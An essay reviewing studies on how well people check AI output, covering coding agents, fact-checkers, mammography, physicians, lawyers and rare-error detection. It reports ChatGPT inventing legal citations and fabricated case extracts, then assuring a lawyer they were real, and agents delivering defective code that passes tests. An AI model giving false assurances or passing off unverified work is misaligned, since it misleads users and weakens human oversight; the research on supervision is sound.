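Offering several answers was supposed to help people notice when Sonnet's top answer was wrong, but it rarely did. When the top answer was wrong and the right one was also on the list, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on the questions about deceptive messages and 16% of the time on the pairs of chatbot replies. Both kinds of question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have done much better. People couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, but the reason it gave for that answer was presumably more persuasive.

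In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group, and the chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male. The user then asked for a definite answer about their gender, and the chatbot replied that it had no such information. All three people without help called this reply deceptive, which was correct according to the answer key. Sonnet's list included the right reason for calling it deceptive, but also the argument that the reply was truthful because the chatbot didn't have the information. Two of the three people who saw the list chose the wrong answer.

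Gemini's method was supposed to give people the parts of a question on which the model had low confidence. On the cultural knowledge questions, though, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person. People mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

Sometimes the help misled people without giving them a wrong final answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer and 60 years after a certain Danish producer. Gemini had found the right director, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the method showed people only the smaller questions and some of the answers. The three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and ended up with a different wrong director. One had seen Refn's name as an uncertain suggestion, then convinced themselves it was wrong.

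### Supervising a coding agent

AI agents usually deliver finished work, often after it has passed an automatic test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people supervise such work. In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment describing the problem. In the last two, it contained a *silent defect*, a mistake that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

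Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required automatic check, but many of these efforts could not have found the problem. In 23 cases, they only did general things, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code. In 40 cases, they examined something specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. People overlooked that evidence in five cases, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and fixed it in the remaining 26. Two more defects were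 discovered in other ways.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have given a nonzero balance. That test takes seconds to run. Thinking of it is harder, and making tests faster to run doesn't help with that.

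Programming skill did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, and people who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding the agents' mistakes.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Confidence hardly changed, even among people who had just learned they had handed in faulty code.

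A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

Passing checks reassured at least some participants. One said that when the supplied checks and their own tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But every silent defect came with a passing check, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have looked harder without the passing check.

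### Do people look less when a machine has looked first?

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, came closer to testing this. They asked 208 people to judge eight claims each with the help of an AI fact-checker, which was wrong about half of them. For each claim, everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. Two of the three groups also got a written explanation, one of the verdict and the other of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

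When the AI gave no written explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57% when it gave one summarising the evidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation, alone or with just one of the documents, often gave people enough to decide.

But reading less didn't clearly lead to more mistakes. Participants used the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The explanations quoted or described specific parts of the documents, which may have made it easier to check a verdict without reading everything. Some participants said an explanation had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

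Participants could also avoid a wrong verdict without finding the error, by choosing "do more research", which didn't require them to do any. They turned down 27% of the right verdicts too. In an office, somebody would have to spend time checking those claims.

The setting also encouraged people to look at the evidence. The documents were in the same window, and the instructions focused on whether the AI was reliable. When the researchers tested an earlier version that asked only whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI's output.

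The older experiment by Si and colleagues had less encouraging results for showing people a source and an explanation together. Where ChatGPT was wrong, a group that saw both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. The group that saw both was no faster either, at 2.7 minutes per claim. With 16 people in each group, the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation helped people catch errors once they had the source.

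Si and colleagues also gave people two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. With no single verdict to follow, people were more accurate where ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong (56%, up from 35%) but less accurate where it was right (73%, down from 87%).

These experiments suggest that people can check less themselves when an AI has checked first. Whether more errors then get through seems to depend on what people still see. If an explanation points to a particular sentence in a source, they can check it, but a fluent summary may only make them more likely to agree.

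### Why did AI help in breast screening?

The most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). With AI, the software first scored each woman's images for risk from 1 to 10. According to Live Science's *A second set of eyes*, one radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could also highlight suspicious areas.

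Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly given the all-clear, so AI didn't increase the rate of false alarms. An earlier analysis, reported by ecancer, found that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, which implies that only about one woman in eight had her images read twice.

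AI probably prevented a smaller share of misses than the quarter or so implied by the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%. The trial's figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, but interval cancers fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still be valuable, but the 80.5% partly reflects more cancers being found overall.

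Even so, AI support let radiologists find more cancers with far fewer readings. Several differences from the other experiments could explain why it worked so well:

- **Trained readers.** Radiologists have spent years learning what cancer looks like on a mammogram. Shi and colleagues recruited people online, and many of them had probably never judged a robot's plan before. In the programming study, too, skilled people caught more of the AI's mistakes.
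- **A fixed task.** Radiologists answer the same question about every image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. It is easy to overlook something in such work, and a highlighted area tells the radiologist where to look again. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in tasks like this, where AI flags something that a doctor can then inspect.
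- **A tested tool.** Researchers have measured what the software misses. In a study of past screenings, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in the Swedish trial gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Testing in one place may not be enough, though. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a Google system tested on almost 116,000 mammograms still needed adjusting when the researchers tried it out at 12 sites.
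- **A designed workflow.** The score determined how many radiologists would read an image, so the second readings went to the women most likely to have cancer. In the other experiments, each person decided for themselves how closely to check.

The trial changed the whole screening process at once, so it can't show which of these mattered most.

It also doesn't show that radiologists got better at catching the AI's mistakes. The published results don't include how often they found a cancer in an image the software had scored as low risk. One radiologist read each of these images instead of two, so a cancer the software missed had fewer chances of being noticed. Radiologists may have caught fewer of the AI's misses while the AI caught more of theirs, and the total would still have improved.

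In another Swedish study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious. The AI could then add to what people found without influencing their first reading, but every mammogram still needed two radiologists.

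## How do experts and non-experts differ when they check?

Expertise often makes people better checkers, as it did in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. But doctors and lawyers also accept wrong AI output in their own fields, sometimes even when checking it would take only a minute.

An expert can notice when something looks wrong, identify the check that would settle it, and judge the result. AI now gives non-experts some of these abilities, to varying degrees.

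### A patient and a doctor read the same answer

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians judge AI reasoning, mentions a model that suggested a large infusion of fluid for acute kidney injury after heart failure. Extra fluid helps when kidneys fail because dehydration has reduced their blood supply. But a weak heart may not cope with the extra fluid, which can then collect in the lungs. Suppose a patient with both conditions reads similar advice at home, to drink several litres of water a day, and his doctor reads it too.

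**Noticing.** The doctor remembers the patient's heart condition and pauses over the advice. The patient may see nothing odd, since he has probably heard that water is good for the kidneys. A model might warn him if he asked how the advice could harm someone with his medical history. But he would have to ask without having noticed a problem, and mention his heart, which he may not think is relevant. Routinely asking this question about every risky answer can partly make up for not noticing.

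**Choosing a check.** The doctor knows she needs to find out whether the patient has too much fluid in his body or too little. She can look at the veins in his neck, listen to his lungs and compare his weight with last week's. AI helps the patient a lot here, because in a few seconds it can list these checks, explain what each would show and draft a question for the clinic.

**Judging the result.** Suppose he has gained three kilograms in a week. A model can tell him that this often means fluid is building up, but then he is relying on a model again, and he can't tell whether it has overlooked something, such as a change in his medicines. The doctor can interpret the weight gain in light of everything else she knows about him. Some results don't need such judgment. If the AI said that a particular guideline recommends extra water for people with heart failure, he could open the guideline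 and check.

AI therefore helps non-experts most with choosing a check and least with judging a result that is open to interpretation. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein argues that people outside their own field don't know what a good answer looks like, so they judge by fluency and structure, and that they may never learn that an answer was wrong. He considers experts safer because they keep the skills needed to detect errors.

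*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in science, describes a "cognitive gap" between the effort needed to check an AI contribution and the expertise, attention and capacity a researcher has available. On this view, expertise isn't enough without attention and capacity, so a specialist with twenty patients waiting may check no better than someone without the training.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

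In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly described 936 tasks they had used it for. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically, and rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks.

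In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of confidence in the AI went with roughly half the odds that someone reported thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability went with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output went with about 36% higher odds. Someone who rated themselves one point higher on both, and the AI one point lower, would have about three and a half times the odds of the person they were compared with.

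If these patterns hold for checking, the people least able to catch an error are also the least likely to look for one. Of the 319 participants, 58 described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answers, such as not knowing the subject well enough. Others doubted their grammar or their ability to write a legal letter, and accepted the AI's version by default. By contrast, a nurse compared an AI-written pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics with her hospital's guidelines, which a patient might not have known existed.

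All of this is self-reported, and "critical thinking" covered more than checking, such as setting goals, improving prompts and adjusting the tone of a draft. Only 114 participants described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. People can be confident without being skilled. The relationship could also run the other way, because someone who examines an answer closely and finds mistakes will have less confidence in the AI.

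Lee and colleagues' survey found no clear relationship between general trust in AI and critical thinking. They suggest that their questions about confidence in each task had already captured the effect of general trust. When Yazan and colleagues recorded people's browsing, however, general trust was the strongest predictor of checking.

### What beginners notice

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney. Over a semester of coursework, the students recorded 962 exchanges with AI in journals. They rated each answer as perfect, slightly flawed or badly hallucinated, and described what they did about the imperfect ones.

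They rated 82% of the 962 answers perfect and reported intervening 172 times. In 74% of these interventions, the answer didn't suit the task, for example because it was too general or went beyond the project's scope. Only 17% involved something incorrect, which amounts to 29 answers, or 3% of the total.

Shakiba and Chaffey conclude that teachers should train students to judge whether an answer fits its purpose, as well as whether it is accurate. That seems right, but their data could also mean that students missed technical mistakes they didn't know enough to recognize. A student designing a workflow for a medical device knows what the device is for, so she can tell when an answer doesn't take that into account, but she may not know enough software engineering to spot a technical mistake. Nobody independently checked the answers, so we can't tell how many of the 790 "perfect" ones contained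 errors.

The course may also explain the pattern. The students mostly worked on requirements and designs instead of writing code, and an answer about a design is more often unsuitable than false. They had to describe an intervention only when they rated the answer as flawed, so the journals probably missed many changes to answers they rated perfect.

When the students did intervene, they most often edited the answer themselves or rewrote the prompt. They brought in a document, reference or other outside evidence in only eight of the 172 interventions, and worked out what a specific error was in only twelve. An edit can make an answer fit the project better but leave a false claim in place.

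### When doctors get wrong advice

If experts keep the skills to detect errors, as Stein argues, wrong advice should do them little harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this prediction in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases.

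Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given some wrong ones. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in top-diagnosis accuracy was about 29 percentage points on the three cases where the second group had wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

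The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but the trial can't fully separate that from the loss of good advice, because it compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice and had no group working without AI. Some of the doctors who got a case wrong might have got it wrong on their own. The training didn't prevent the drop, and we can't tell whether it made the drop smaller, because all the doctors had taken the course.

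*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. The paper also describes three randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so their expertise did not reliably improve on the AI's performance.

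*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what goes wrong. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions unaided. After each question, they saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their first answers show what they thought before the AI influenced them, but the study had no randomised control group.

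The AI helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers becoming right and 23 right answers becoming wrong. In 48 cases, the doctor had started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Whether the doctor held firm depended heavily on the sources:

| The doctor was right and the AI was wrong | Doctor kept the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| No source seemed to support the AI | 23 of 25 (92%) |
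| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These doctors did check, since the researchers had asked them to assess every source, and many changed their minds because of what they read. It was reasonable to be swayed by the sources, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the question saw a supporting source, compared with 66% of the others. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, a source that seemed supportive also made the doctor more likely to accept the correction (77%, compared with 34%).

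The hard part was judging the result. The AI had chosen which passages to show, and a genuine textbook passage can seem to support a wrong answer if it concerns a slightly different condition or leaves out an exception. Doctors who searched themselves might have found the relevant passage. However, the numbers are small, and doctors who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support in an ambiguous source.

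The physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* were sceptical largely because models didn't show how they had gathered the evidence for a diagnosis. Showing the sources answers that objection, but it also removes a reason for caution when the sources are misleading.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Finding out whether a court decision exists takes no skill, unlike judging a rash against a textbook. A lawyer can type the citation into a legal database and know within a minute or two. Lawyers are trained to check citations, have a professional duty to do so, and risk a judge's sanction if they don't. If people check whenever checking is quick and errors have serious consequences, invented citations should almost never reach a court.

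Yet Blanchard and colleagues cite a database of 1,434 court cases involving AI hallucinations. Many of these cases involve qualified lawyers, though not all are lawyers' mistakes. The best-known database of this kind, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, also covers people who represented themselves.

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with more than thirty years in practice, represented a passenger suing an airline in *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023. He used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's argument that the passenger had sued too late, and the reply cited several decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court.

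The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cases, and the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca and Schwartz then filed extracts from the decisions that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in the standard legal databases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

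Schwartz said he hadn't known ChatGPT could invent a case. When the other side couldn't find the decisions, he assumed they were unpublished or hard to obtain. His firm's research service had limited coverage of federal cases, so checking was a little less convenient for him than for most lawyers. LoDuca said he had trusted a colleague of many years and had not read the cases. As in Hardwig's chains of authorities, each person relied on someone else, and nobody at the end of the chain had seen the evidence.

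Lijo's model explains why having a quick check available made no difference to Schwartz. Schwartz believed that invented cases were impossible, and even a one-second check looks like a waste of time to someone who thinks the error rate is zero. The airline's lawyers had similar training, and checking took them similar effort, but they had a strong reason to look for flaws in the other side's argument.

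Lawyers can hardly give that explanation now, after years of publicity about invented cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer told the court that he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then run the result through other AI tools to check for errors. He had not read the final version before filing it. The court fined him $10,000.

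He asked another AI to look for mistakes, which was quick but the wrong check for this kind of error. It is much weaker than looking up each case, and it may have made the lookup seem unnecessary. He knew enough to choose a better check, since looking up cases is a basic part of a lawyer's training. But he apparently thought of the AI as an editor that would change his wording, not as a source of new claims about the law. The participants who told Ryser and colleagues that they verified everything but relied on AI summaries without question may have made a similar mistake.

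These cases show that trained people sometimes fail to check even when checking is easy. We can't conclude from them that effort is irrelevant, because lawyers who look up every citation never appear in such a database.

### When the expert's job becomes checking

In some fields, checking now makes up much of experts' work. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network with the smallest total length of links, like the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the network, and another that achieved exact proportion by making random choices. For decades, they had not known whether a method could achieve exact proportion without randomness.

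Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as writing that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with minimal human intellectual intervention. They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) addresses a related problem and describes a more even division of labour. Its authors developed the main ideas in discussions with a model, then verified that everything, including the references, was correct and original.

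Someone without their training could have given the same model the same problem and perhaps received the same argument, but would not have known whether to believe it. A machine-checked proof removes part of this disadvantage but doesn't supply understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in one day, some with machine-checked proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which claims that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for years but found much of the written proof unclear. At that point, almost no human had understood any of the new proofs.

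Most sciences have no equivalent of a proof-checking program. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that using AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, and that they wanted more help verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

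Testing a hypothesis is somewhat different from checking an AI's work. A biologist has to run the experiment whether the idea came from a model or a student, and the experiment takes as long as it did before. AI has mainly given her more ideas to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats the validation of a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. When there are more ideas to test, an expert's ability to notice which ones look wrong becomes more useful because it saves experiments.

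Chat records give some sign that scientists direct their attention sensibly when they use AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise. Unlike a survey, these records don't depend on anyone's memory. But a follow-up message isn't necessarily a check, and it goes back to the same model. The records also can't show how often scientists left the chat and looked at the data themselves.

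In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser argues that AI will make expertise more valuable, because somebody very skilled has to check answers at the frontier of research. He expects checking to get harder as AI takes over the easier problems, because people will understand less of the field around each answer. His argument is strongest in fields like medicine, where results need interpretation, and weaker in mathematics, where a program can already confirm that a proof is correct, although people still need experts to explain it. It also assumes that experts will keep skills they use less often.

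*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, points out that more capable models can help with verification but may also lead researchers to work in fields beyond their immediate knowledge. A biologist who once asked a statistician to analyse her data can now have a model do it in minutes. She can tell whether the result makes biological sense, but she may be no better able than a non-expert to notice if the model has treated ten measurements of one mouse as if they came from ten mice.

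## Do people stop checking as AI gets better?

More capable models usually make fewer mistakes, so people who check their output find errors less often. Some people then stop checking, as a few survey respondents in the study by Kelley and colleagues said they had. Others keep checking but overlook the rare errors that remain, or gradually lose the skill to recognise them. There is good evidence that people overlook rare things, but hardly any of it comes from people checking AI-written work.

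### Checks that find nothing

Universities often tell students to verify everything an AI produces. Michael Rowe argues in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* that this advice backfires. He says universities want to teach a skill, but also have an unstated hope that students who keep checking will catch the AI in mistakes and become sceptical. This worked while mistakes were frequent and crude. As models improve, the remaining mistakes are rare and plausible, and they mostly occur where students were never able to check well. A student checks, finds nothing, and concludes that the tool is reliable. Rowe compares this to extinction in psychology, where a behaviour fades once it stops being rewarded.

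A student who judges an AI by the mistakes she finds could overestimate how much it has improved. Suppose, hypothetically, that an old model gets 20% of answers wrong and she catches 80% of the errors. In 100 answers, she finds 16 mistakes and misses 4. A newer model gets only 4% wrong, but its mistakes are so plausible that she catches only a quarter of them, so she finds 1 and misses 3. Based on the mistakes she found, she would conclude that the new model is 16 times as reliable, when it is actually five times as reliable and she misses almost as many errors as before.

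This happens only because her catch rate fell. If she still caught 80% of errors, finding fewer would be good evidence that the model had improved, and she would be right to trust it more. Rowe doesn't measure students' catch rates, and I doubt that they fall equally for every kind of error, since checking whether a reference exists is as easy as it ever was.

People seem to respond to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. If this also works in reverse, people will rely on AI more as visible errors become rarer. However, the experiment measured how much people used the tool, not whether they checked its work.

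The habit of checking may also fade more slowly than Rowe suggests. In many experiments, habits rewarded only now and then outlasted those rewarded every time, so an occasional caught error may keep someone checking for a long time. Many people also have other reasons to check. An auditor whose employer requires her to check work and sign for it gets paid for doing so whether or not she finds anything.

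Rowe wants teachers to keep verification. He would teach students to tell which claims they can check independently and which they can accept only by trusting the source, and have them practise on checks that give a clear result. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the general public may give up fact-checking once AI is right often enough.

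### Watching a machine that usually works

Psychologists studied this kind of inattention in simulated cockpits decades before chatbots. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures than the others did. But when monitoring the engines was their only task, people did it well with either system.

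Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

These findings probably apply better to AI agents than to AI-written documents. A person monitoring a system has to notice a failure as it happens, but can check a document later. Handling an agent's repeated requests for permission while answering email is much more like monitoring a cockpit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described,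 and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

People may not notice their own inattention. Before the main programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a smaller study with 12 people. The participants accepted plausible output without evaluating it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

Someone can keep checking and still catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find target objects in simulated baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

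*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists, where only about 1% of images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways and each image had only one reader in the clinic. But the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

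People can miss a much larger share of targets when those targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million searches in a mobile game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see.

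People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they call an unclear object a target. Their minds also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare.

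Telling people to slow down is unlikely to fix this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including forced delays and showing searchers which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. In the paper's own experiments, people found more real targets when the researchers mixed in extra targets and pointed those out afterwards. This seems to have worked by making targets feel more common, and it helped mainly with targets that resembled the extra ones.

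A second person doesn't always help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed one, and students knew this, they still missed 51% of those images on average. Majority votes of seven students appeared to miss slightly more, because voting corrects an error only when a minority makes it.

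### Does a better AI still leave fewer errors?

The low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit of a better AI but usually doesn't cancel it. Suppose people miss errors in drafts at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed targets. If 10% of drafts are wrong and people miss 16% of the errors, 16 errors per 1,000 drafts get through. If 1% are wrong and people miss 30%, only 3 get through. A tenfold drop in errors therefore cuts the number that get through about fivefold.

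The results from the airport game are less reassuring. When an item was in 100 of every 10,000 bags, players missed it 8% of the time, so it got through 8 times. When an item was in only 15 of every 10,000, they missed it 73% of the time, so it got through about 11 times. If people's attention to AI errors fell as steeply, a model could make far fewer errors without reducing the number that reach the reader.

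These numbers come from people searching pictures, and checking a document can be quite different. Skimming a report in the hope that any mistake will catch your eye is similar to searching baggage. But someone who checks all nine figures against the company's accounts compares each pair of numbers whether or not she expects a mismatch. She could still become careless, but she doesn't depend on an error standing out.

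Experiments on AI output can't show how large the low-prevalence effect is, because the AI in them usually makes too many errors. In most of the experiments described earlier, it was wrong between a fifth and half of the time. The AI that people use at work may be wrong once in a hundred times. If the effect applies to documents and code, people at work probably catch a smaller share of the AI's errors than the participants did.

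### Do people lose the skill to check?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the routine work and leave an operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely control a process by hand become worse at it, so they are least prepared for the emergencies that the automation can't handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training.

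Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. In their view, people who delegate analysis or programming get less practice in the judgment they need to supervise it, and beginners may never develop that judgment. They also worry that careless approval of flawed work could train later models to produce similar work, since developers often train models on people's reactions to earlier output.

The best-known evidence of skill loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma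 in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% on days without AI and 25.3% on days with it.

The centres assigned days with and without AI at random, but the comparison that suggests skill loss is between the periods before and after AI arrived, and other things changed between them. The centres did 74% more colonoscopies in the second period, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when unusually good results return to normal. On the other hand, the second group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen slightly.

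Even if AI caused the drop, I doubt lack of practice explains it. The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and they did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. They probably didn't forget how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If they're right, the drop was a form of complacency that continued when AI was off.

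A longer study found no such drop. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed colonoscopies at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others stayed about the same.

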